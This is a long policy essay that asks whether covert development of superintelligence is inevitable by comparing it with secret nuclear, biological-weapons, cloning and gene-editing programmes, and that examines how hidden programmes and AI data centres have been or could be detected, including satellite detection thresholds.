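South Africa succeeded in building nuclear weapons covertly. It began a programme in 1974 and, after fifteen years and about $250 million, had six bombs, each roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A First in the Age of the Atom*. Other countries had long suspected this, but the government admitted nothing.

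President F. W. de Klerk then got rid of the bombs almost as quietly. According to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, he ordered their destruction on 26 February 1990, South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and in March 1993 he told parliament what had happened. International inspectors confirmed the dismantling that summer.

De Klerk says in Gulf News' *South Africa* that the collapse of Soviet communism had removed one of the country's main fears, so keeping the weapons "no longer made any sense". Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and South Africa's isolated economy stood to gain from better relations abroad. Others suspect that white leaders did not want to hand the bomb to a government led by the African National Congress (ANC). De Klerk denies this, according to The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons*,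 which questions whether all his security officials shared his reasoning. The timing can't settle the question, because he gave the order in the same month that he released Nelson Mandela and lifted the ban on the ANC.

De Klerk had reasons to keep quiet about disarming, too. Mail & Guardian's *SA the only country to have dismantled its nuclear weapons capability* (2021) reports that the government feared a right-wing coup and waited to tell the public until it had won a whites-only referendum on its reforms. When it did tell them, one member of parliament called de Klerk a traitor.

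### Did the treaty do it?

Scholars who credit the NPT with limiting proliferation argue that inspections make cheating riskier and reassure countries about what their neighbours are doing. Sceptics reply that countries join because they had no plans for a bomb, so membership reflects intentions they already had. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out both views and leans towards the first. Sweden fits the second fairly well, since Erlander had changed his mind about the bomb seven years before his country signed.

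Statistical studies disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reduces proliferation. Of the 13 that CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. They estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. The comparison could still mislead, because a government that secretly wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide its intentions.

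Even if the treaty caused all of that difference, it would not refute the claim that somebody will try. Suppose each of about 190 members had an independent 1.14% chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year. The chance that at least one was doing so would be 1 − 0.9886¹⁹⁰, or about 89%. Most members are far from able to build a bomb, so this overstates the danger, but it shows how a treaty could cut each country's chance by five-sixths and still leave at least one member cheating in most years.

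Sceptics prefer the Free Beacon essay's count of four new nuclear powers since the treaty: Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The count is a little imprecise, because Israel probably had its first weapons by 1967, before the treaty existed, while South Africa built its bombs afterwards and is left out only because it gave them up. Dalton (2026) adds that the ambitions of Israel, India and Pakistan mostly predate the non-proliferation system. Those three never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew three years before its first test. No country has produced a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's inspections. The sceptics are right that the treaty did not stop determined outsiders, but their count is much weaker evidence on whether a member can cheat and get away with it.

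### Protection, pressure, cost and lack of interest

The same essay gives the credit to American power. Good evidence supports part of this. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics with a study of South Korea and found that a promise of protection makes a country significantly less inclined to seek its own bomb. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that a credible promise can also have the opposite effect, because an ally may fear that its protector will drag it into a nuclear war and may respond by building up its own forces.

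The United States has used threats as well as promises. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) explains why the threat of sanctions is more effective than the record of imposed sanctions suggests. Since the late 1970s, governments that depended heavily on the United States have held back from starting programmes because they expected to lose a great deal if it punished them. Those that went ahead were isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions imposed on them mostly failed.

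Cost deters countries from building nuclear weapons less than one might expect. South Africa spent about $42 million per bomb, and SIPRI estimates that North Korea, a very poor country, may have assembled around 60 warheads. But cost did matter in Sweden, where every service chief had other things he would rather spend the money on.

The remaining explanation is that most leaders don't want nuclear weapons very much. Hymans (2006), in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, says that the traditional American view, in which every state wants the bomb and only strict controls hold it back, has been a very poor guide to history. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, he studied leaders from France, Australia, Argentina and India and found that the few with definite nuclear ambitions shared an outlook he calls "oppositional nationalist". Such leaders see their nation as locked in conflict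 with a particular foreign enemy and as at least that enemy's equal. This is hard to test from outside, because a government's outlook is usually clearest after it has acted. If Hymans is right, counting capable countries greatly overstates the danger, but a single election can change a country's intentions.

All of these explanations work better for middle powers than for great powers. No country could offer the Soviet Union the kind of protection that the United States offered South Korea, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all built nuclear weapons, but none had promised not to, so their record doesn't show that great powers always break such promises.

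### Second thoughts in Seoul and Tokyo

If American protection reduces the number of attempts, doubts about that protection should increase it. South Korea and Japan are current test cases. South Korean conservatives have campaigned for a national bomb for over a decade, and in 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke publicly about the country's capacity to build one. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* attributes the debate mainly to North Korea's weapons, with worries about how long American protection will last making it worse. An agreement between Washington and Seoul that year calmed the debate somewhat, but it continues in both Seoul and Tokyo. The Free Beacon essay says that an overwhelming majority of South Koreans want the bomb. Dalton reports similar talk in Warsaw, and some in Washington now ask whether it would be so bad if an ally had one.

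The treaty is under strain. In May 2026 its members failed, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a final document.

Either country could have the ability to build a bomb without building one. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, revisits his argument that this ability alone can give a country some of the benefits of deterrence. That gives governments a reason to stop short of a bomb, which keeps the number of nuclear powers down but leaves those governments much closer to a bomb if they change their minds. The debate over building a bomb is also taking place in newspapers and election campaigns, so if South Korea did go nuclear, it might well announce that it was leaving the treaty rather than secretly violate it.

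### Why there are edited children but no known clones

Reproductive cloning means making a baby who is a genetic copy of an existing person. It might take only a fertility clinic and a few skilled embryologists, whereas building a nuclear weapon takes a government. If covert development were inevitable whenever many people were capable of it, someone should have cloned a person by now.

Researchers at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 by fusing a cell from an adult ewe's udder with an egg whose nucleus they had removed, then implanting the embryo in another ewe. Many people expected a human clone within a few years. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced one but never let independent scientists test the child. In 2013 a team in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells but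 did not try to start a pregnancy. In January 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported cloning two macaque monkeys by essentially the same method used for Dolly. As of late 2026, nobody has verified the birth of a human clone. A cloned child would look like any other, so we can't rule out a secret case, but such a sensational secret would be hard to keep for thirty years.

Gene editing went very differently. Chinese scientists published the first attempt to edit human embryos in 2015, using embryos that could not have become babies. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable a gene that HIV relies on to enter cells. The fathers he recruited had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to stop them passing it on. A journalist found the trial's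 registration and broke the story just before He Jiankui was ready to announce it. A third edited child had been born by the time a Chinese court found that his team had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison.

About three and a half years after scientists first edited human embryos, gene-edited babies were born in secret. Scientists first cloned human embryos good enough to yield stem cells more than a decade ago, but no cloned baby is known to have been born. Law doesn't explain the difference, since Chinese rules forbade creating either kind of baby, and the United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning.

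Biology explains a good deal of it:

| Project | Embryos transferred | Recipients or transfers | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 29 | 13 ewes | 1 |
| Macaques, from fetal cells | 79 | 21 females | 2 |
| Macaques, from adult cells | 181 | 42 females | 2, both of which soon died |
| He's first edited pregnancy | 11 | 6 transfers | 2 |

Cloning an adult human at the success rate of the macaque experiments would take dozens of surrogate mothers, most of whom would lose their pregnancies, and any of them might reveal the project. He Jiankui only had to add gene editing to ordinary fertility treatment. He also accepted poor results: his edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was imitating, and they may not have reached every cell. People working in secret who accept such results can finish sooner than a careful expert would predict.

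There is also less demand for human cloning than for gene editing. Hardly anyone needs a clone, since infertile couples have other options, and a scientist who made one could expect more disgust than admiration. Editing could prevent inherited disease and perhaps, one day, make children healthier or cleverer. He Jiankui seems to have expected fame. Several American scientists knew something of his plans beforehand, and some objected, but none alerted the public.

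In 2025 a few American start-ups began working openly on embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding and said it would not try to create a baby unless research showed that the method was safe. Congress has blocked American regulators from considering such trials, and the company has reportedly looked at countries with looser rules. If one of those countries allowed the work, the company would not need to do it in secret.

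Even so, the only known edited children are He's three. Many laboratories could have copied him, but his prison sentence, the near-universal condemnation from other scientists, and the lack of any legal way to sell the result probably discouraged them.

### Does AI meet these conditions?

Attempts have been rare where the technology offered little that people could not get another way, where many people would have to know about the work, and where those able to do it had a lot to lose. Lone attempts are still possible under these conditions, as South Africa and He Jiankui showed.

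AI does badly on the first condition because companies can sell each model they build on the way to superintelligence. A ban would not remove the demand for what superintelligence might provide. It would also leave a large legal AI industry where developers could hide forbidden work, much as Sweden's weapon designers labelled their work as protection research.

Commercial interests can also discourage a company from building in secret. Like Miller's dependent states, a company that depends on foreign chips, customers and investors has a great deal to lose if others catch it. It also could not openly sell a system it was not supposed to have. Losing the open market would be a much weaker deterrent for governments, and for companies that wanted the system for their own research or for trading, because they could use it in secret.

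Miller also found that threats kept countries from starting programmes but did not halt those already under way. The leading AI companies have been working towards more capable systems for years, with staff and data centres in place, so they look more like the countries that had already started.

The number of developers is more encouraging for now. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can train the most advanced models, far fewer than the laboratories that could edit an embryo. But the United States and China are the two countries with the least reason to accept another country's protection instead of building their own superintelligence. Smaller countries might settle for access to safe AI systems and a security guarantee, as Sweden settled for cheap uranium and a nuclear umbrella it mistakenly believed it had.

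The two great powers would have to hold back for a different reason, such as Erlander's conclusion that the weapon would make its owner less safe. Some of the people who could build superintelligence already worry about it. According to the Free Beacon essay, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and thousands of AI company employees have since asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The three companies have still kept building more powerful models. Unlike Erlander, each of their leaders can reasonably fear that a competitor will get there first.

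## How often have hidden weapons programmes been found in time?

A government that fears a competitor enough to break an agreement still has to hide the work until it is finished, which is step 4 of the inevitability argument. Nuclear history is the best test of this step. Secret nuclear programmes take years and need a reactor or an enrichment plant, and several intelligence services are usually looking for them.

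### Eight nuclear programmes

The table lists eight countries that hid nuclear work. The dates are approximate, because people disagree about when some of these programmes began and intelligence services don't always reveal when they first noticed one.

| Hidden work | Start | First outside detection | How outsiders found it | Before a weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, reactor at Dimona | 1958 | 1960 | American aerial photographs and informants | Yes, by about seven years |
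| South Africa, bomb programme | 1974 | 1977 | A Soviet satellite photographed a test site | Yes, by about two years |
| Pakistan, enrichment | 1975 | 1978 | Purchases of equipment in Europe | Yes, by several years |
| North Korea, reactor at Yongbyon | 1980 | 1982 | American satellite photographs | Yes; first test in 2006 |
| Iraq, enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | A defector, then inspectors after a lost war | Yes; none built |
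| Iran, enrichment | 1987 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group named the site | Yes; no known weapon |
| Libya, enrichment | 1997 | 2000 | Spies inside its supplier's network | Yes; none built |
| Syria, reactor at al-Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building | Yes; none built |

Outsiders found all eight programmes before the country had a weapon, but they then failed to stop Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea from building one.

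The eight programmes stayed hidden for a combined total of about 43 years, which means a hidden programme had about a 19% chance of being detected each year. At that rate, a five-year project would have a 36% chance of finishing undetected, and a ten-year project a 13% chance.

These figures overstate the chance of detection, because the table can't include programmes that nobody found. If two more programmes had each run for ten years and then closed without anyone noticing, the yearly chance of detection would drop to about 13%, and a ten-year project would have a one-in-four chance of finishing unnoticed. Some small efforts came to light only because the government admitted to them. In 2004, for example, South Korea told inspectors that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier.

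The table is less likely to omit a finished arsenal. Since 1945 many governments have fallen, opened their archives or lost scientists to other countries, and none of this has revealed a nuclear-armed state that nobody had suspected. When South Africa admitted in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons, it confirmed what other countries already believed.

The table also makes detection look more complete than it was. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which would give it a second route to the bomb in addition to the reactor they had been watching for twenty years. Outsiders first saw a working enrichment plant in November 2010, when North Korea, which had by then tested two bombs, showed one to visiting American scientists.

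Even a well-observed programme can produce a surprise. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a study by the political scientist Alex Bollfrass, describes how British intelligence promised ministers in 1969 that it could give six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground test. The intelligence assessment added that India could prepare a single demonstration explosion in secret. India carried one out in May 1974, and British intelligence gave no warning. The British had known for years that India could build a device, but had misjudged whether it would.

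### Iraq's secret work at an inspected site

Until 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked the nuclear material and buildings that a country had declared. Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors went there about twice a year, counted the fuel and found none missing. In other buildings on the site, Iraqi scientists were developing a way to enrich uranium for bombs.

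Iraq had turned to enrichment after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. Its main method used calutrons, machines in which a powerful magnet bends a beam of uranium atoms so that the lighter ones, which a bomb needs, separate from the heavier ones. The Americans had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project, then abandoned them as wasteful and published much of the design. The consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors would not recognise a secret factory that ran on a new principle, but Iraq's use of this old method also came as a surprise.

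The Iraqis also tried centrifuges. Wood, Glaser and Kemp write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) that the effort began in the summer of 1987 and floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped. Iraq tested a machine just before the Gulf War reached the country in January 1991. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who was selling centrifuge designs and parts on the black market, had also offered to help, but the Iraqis suspected a sting and turned him down.

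After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much greater powers. A defector described the calutrons, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying them away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme the following month.

The table lists Iraq as a programme found before a weapon was built, but luck played a large part in the discovery. Iraq had hidden the work for nine years and might have kept it hidden if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait. After the invasion, he started a crash programme to make one bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting. Iraq is the strongest nuclear case for the view that a treaty member can cheat under inspection without being caught.

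As Allison and Herzog (2025) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the discovery also led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider rights. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997. Countries that accept it must report on their whole nuclear industry, including mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit at short notice, ask to see undeclared buildings, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. With these rights, inspectors could have looked inside the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

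### Natanz and Fordow

Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and parts from Khan's network in 1987. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites, including one at Natanz in central Iran. Western intelligence services may have known about it already. Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants there. Wood and colleagues note that by then the programme had run in secret for more than 15 years.

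Inspectors soon discovered that Iran had carried out enrichment experiments without reporting them. They also found traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad. Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with small amounts of uranium gas in 1999 and 2002.

Iran had achieved little in the fifteen years its programme went undetected. It first tested a complete set of 164 linked centrifuges in April 2006, nearly four years after the exiles' announcement, and even then it produced only tiny amounts of low-enriched uranium. Whether inspectors find a project in time depends on how close it is to finishing, and a slow one can still be years from success after a decade in secret.

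Iran's second hidden plant, at Fordow, was a better attempt at concealment. Iran dug it into a mountain near Qom and designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year. On 25 September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France jointly revealed it. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it had realised that others knew. Western intelligence services had by then been watching the site for several years, and the plant did not start enriching uranium until late 2011.

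Natanz stayed hidden for many years before the exiles named it, but intelligence services found Fordow during construction. After 2002 they knew which country to watch, which companies it bought from and which engineers it employed. A state that has already been caught cheating is easier to catch again, so Fordow is weaker evidence of how well those services would do against a country they had no reason to suspect.

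### A bomb factory in a school cafeteria

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who studied how centrifuges spread, thinks the next plant may be much harder to find. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Kemp describes the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under a single roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough material for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria and ran on one diesel generator. Kemp put the cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

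The difference comes from how well each machine separates the two kinds of uranium. The Oak Ridge plant pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, and each stage multiplied the ratio of light to heavy uranium atoms by at most 1.004, so the plant needed thousands of stages. Wood and colleagues put the figure for a centrifuge at 1.2 to 1.5, so 30 to 40 stages are enough to reach bomb grade.

They also explain why such a plant is hard to detect. Infrared cameras can't pick it out because it uses only about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a restaurant or canteen, whereas the older kind of plant uses 10,000. The building can look like any other factory. Most of the pipes are below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in rather than gas leaking out, and instruments have to be within a few kilometres to detect the little that escapes. Inspectors could use these instruments to confirm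 a suspicion about a particular building, but not to search a country.

Kemp's study of nine countries cast doubt on whether export controls work, and in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) he argues that nearly every state could make basic centrifuges. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that governments should therefore pay more attention to the reasons countries want a bomb, such as fear of their neighbours or a wish for status.

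Outsiders did find the secret centrifuge programmes of Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya, and Fordow was close to the size Kemp has in mind. These discoveries came from defectors, exiles, spies and purchase records, and none depended on sensing a plant's heat or gas from a distance. Kemp and his co-authors are right that a small plant gives off almost no signal, but a programme also includes people who may talk and suppliers who keep invoices.

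Kemp could answer that all four programmes depended heavily on foreign designs, parts or experts. A country that trained its own engineers and made its own parts would leave fewer invoices and avoid black-market dealers whom foreign spies were following. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. If one of them had tried to hide a small plant, the methods that exposed Iran might not have found it.

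No known case combines home-made centrifuges, a small hidden plant and a determined search by others, which leaves a gap in the evidence. But even self-reliant programmes have to obtain uranium and turn it into a gas before they can enrich it. In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, Kemp (2008) suggested looking for the plants that make this gas, because the gas they release forms particles that can drift through the air. Bollfrass reports in an article for Good Authority that intelligence services were usually less accurate about countries that imported a lot of their technology, so a country that does without imports may not become as hard to assess as Kemp fears.

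### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Biological weapons are easier to hide than centrifuges, because a laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria to test a vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons but provided for no inspections. Britain's draft included some verification, which the Americans and Soviets removed when they negotiated the final text.

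The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, at about the same time as it was starting a much larger weapons programme than the one it already had. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives much of the credit for the new programme to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov saw that the military would pay for it to catch up. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would never fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The programme's scientists used genetic engineering to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria and to combine viruses.

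The Soviet biological weapons programme became the largest in history. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that it had five military sites and nearly 50 research institutes and factories, many of them belonging to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 25,000 to 32,000 people worked in the programme at its peak.

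That many people could keep the secret partly because most of them knew only part of it. Each institute did some real civilian work, which it could describe to the neighbours. Employees with a low clearance were told the rest was for defence against germ attacks. At one virus institute, about 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know that its purpose was offensive. Others surely guessed, but the KGB had two departments in every institute, which gave them good reason to stay quiet.

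The KGB also told the scientists that the United States was secretly doing the same. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. But American agencies were feeding the Soviets false hints that it continued, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their history of the Soviet programme, call this "a horrendous mistake". No known Soviet document mentions the hints, so they may have made no difference. Still, without inspections, neither side could have shown the other that it had stopped.

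The first strong sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme was an accident. In April 1979, maintenance workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores blew out over the city, killing at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of American intelligence files, describes how the news reached the West that October through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then re-examined satellite pictures from the spring and noticed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant. They also noticed that the defence minister had visited the city.

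The Soviets said the victims had eaten infected meat, and they let no foreign investigators in. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review its evidence, and he was not convinced that the plant was to blame. In 1988 Soviet scientists brought autopsy data to the United States, and Meselson called the meat story "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. He could not visit until 1992. Preserved tissue showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, and nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day. His team published these findings in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), fifteen years after the deaths.

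Analysts had used satellite images and émigrés' accounts to reach the right conclusion within about a year, but they couldn't prove it to a sceptical expert, let alone to other governments. They had also seen only a small part of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how big it was. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, followed in 1992 and described still more. Many people had thought American accusations during the 1980s were exaggerated, but the accusations had in fact understated the problem.

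Britain and the United States protested privately in 1990, and Soviet leaders denied everything. In February 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told President George H. W. Bush that the accusations were true. He banned the programme that spring. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying the programme was purely defensive, and the military laboratories remain closed to outsiders.

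The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale for about twenty years and achieved much of what it set out to do. This is the best example for the view that covert development is inevitable, but the convention gave nobody the right to inspect. Inspectors might still have struggled to tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory. They would have had less trouble recognising the production plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, which could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention, which still has none.

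### Weapons that were not there

Inspectors and spies can also wrongly conclude that a weapons programme exists. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the evidence was a shipment of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges but Energy Department experts thought were for artillery rockets. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November, and by early March 2003 they had reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, and American investigators eventually established that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

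This mistake was easier to make because Iraq had fooled inspectors in the 1980s and was still not cooperating fully, so analysts took the lack of evidence as a sign of better concealment. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* adds that Saddam Hussein was probably being deliberately vague about his weapons to deter Iran. The inspections in 2003 worked, but the governments that went to war preferred to believe their own intelligence.

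False alarms are a problem in any search for rare cheaters. Suppose that two out of 100 countries have a secret programme, and that an intelligence service recognises 90% of real programmes but also wrongly suspects 5% of innocent countries. On average it will raise 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so nearly three alarms in four will be wrong. If the service becomes more suspicious to avoid missing a programme, as happened with Iraq before 1991, it becomes more likely to see one that doesn't exist, as happened with Iraq in 2003.

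Researchers disagree about whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. In *Misunderestimation* (2006), the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. They mainly blamed the influence of existing policy on analysts. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, counts overestimates in nine of the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

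Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite result. By his count in Good Authority, American and British estimates during the Cold War were right well over 90% of the time, and underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He treats Iraq in 2003 as a major exception. Continental European intelligence services were wrong about half the time.

Part of the disagreement may come from what they counted. Montgomery and Mount looked only at countries thought to have sought the bomb, where there was a programme to exaggerate. A count of individual estimates can include many reports that a country was not building anything, which are easier to get right. Judgments in this field also go out of date quickly. In 2010 Montgomery told Koch that American claims about North Korean enrichment looked dubious, but North Korea then displayed its centrifuges in November.

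Bollfrass also found that stricter inspections tended to go with better intelligence, even when inspectors checked only declared sites, because their presence made it harder to hide other work nearby. Inspections can also clear innocent countries, which spies can rarely do. That matters because a false alarm can make people doubt a true one. During the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union's allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators including Meselson found no good evidence for it, and Wampler and Blanton think this probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about what American intelligence agencies were saying about Sverdlovsk.

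### Will AI help the hider or the seeker?

The record comes from a time when a secret programme needed many skilled people and a lot of equipment. Allison and Herzog ask what happens if AI can replace some of those people but also help analysts search satellite pictures and trade records. They built a mathematical model of the contest between hiding and detection to compare policies rather than to make a forecast.

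In the model, hiders have a score for their ability to conceal a nuclear programme, and seekers have a score for their ability to find one. The hiders start at 20 and the seekers at 50. The chance that seekers detect an attempt depends on the gap between the scores. It is about even when the scores are level, and it never drops below 10%. Seekers who are ten points ahead detect about 98% of attempts, and seekers who are ten points behind detect about 12%.

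The hiders' score grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because even a brilliant design needs uranium and machinery. Allison and Herzog try three growth rates, which they call Limited, Disruptive and Transformative AI. In these cases the score initially doubles about every three years, every 25 months or every seven months, respectively. The seekers' score rises in jumps, because governments have usually upgraded detection only after a crisis such as Iraq. In the ordinary case, it rises by five points in year three and four more in year seven. In the "moonshot" case, governments invest early and it rises by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six.

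Finally, they assume that each of ten technically advanced countries has a 0.5% chance per year of attempting a secret programme, which works out to one attempt every twenty years on average. In the version of the model they call opportunistic, the rate can rise up to fourfold once the hiders are far ahead. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Growth of hiders' abilities | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, opportunistic | Moonshot, opportunistic |
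|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection nearly eliminates the risk if AI helps hiders slowly, and halves it if AI helps them at a moderate pace. If AI helps them very fast, better detection makes little difference unless countries are also tempted to take advantage, and even then the risk stays above one half. In that case, Allison and Herzog would turn to controlling the AI models and reducing countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

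The bottom row follows almost directly from the assumptions. The hiders can reach 120, and the seekers never get past 82 even with the moonshot, so the hiders are bound to win if they grow quickly. Allison and Herzog give good reasons to expect governments to be slow, such as bureaucracy and small budgets, but nobody has measured either score. If AI improved detection as fast as it improved concealment, the result could be very different.

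Two other choices have opposite effects on the results. The model gives seekers only one chance to catch each attempt, whereas a real programme has to stay hidden year after year. If the 10% minimum chance of detection applied separately to each year, even the weakest seekers would catch 41% of five-year programmes. Allison and Herzog also check their rate of attempts against the four secret programmes that outsiders have exposed since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. That count leaves out any programmes nobody found, so the true rate could be higher.

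Their advice on timing depends less on the exact scores. They find that when the hiders' abilities are growing fast, improving detection two years sooner reduces the risk more than making the improvement twice as large. Governments have usually waited for a scandal instead. They may also need new sources of information. Defectors, foreign engineers and equipment dealers revealed much of what outsiders learned about Iraq, Libya and the Soviet Union, and a programme that used AI in place of some of those people would have fewer who could talk.

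## Could a hidden AI project be found?

Outsiders learned about most secret weapons programmes from people who talked and from suppliers' invoices. A secret AI project would leave the same kinds of evidence. It would also need AI chips, electricity and cooling equipment, which could also reveal it. All these signals get weaker as a project gets smaller, so the chance of finding it depends mainly on how many chips it needs.

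### What satellites can see

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which cooling equipment must remove from the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group uses this equipment to find large AI data centres for its public database. Its analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or a factory. They can then estimate a site's power use from the number and size of the fans. At one Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

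The analysts usually have some idea where to look. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the county and noticed freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes a database that began with 13 American sites holding about 15% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. A small team reached this coverage using public sources. It doesn't measure what share of hidden sites a government would find, because intelligence agencies have better images but a secret project would not announce its sites.

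Satellite images can also be used to check a developer's claims about a publicly known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centres in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee, with the companies' announcements and found that the two did not always match. The study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings and lack a clear visual signature.

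In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 MW, enough to power 10,000 H100 equivalents or about 8,000 American homes. Below that, the cooling equipment starts to look like that of other buildings.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
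| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A cooling tower makes a 10,000-chip site stand out because the site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

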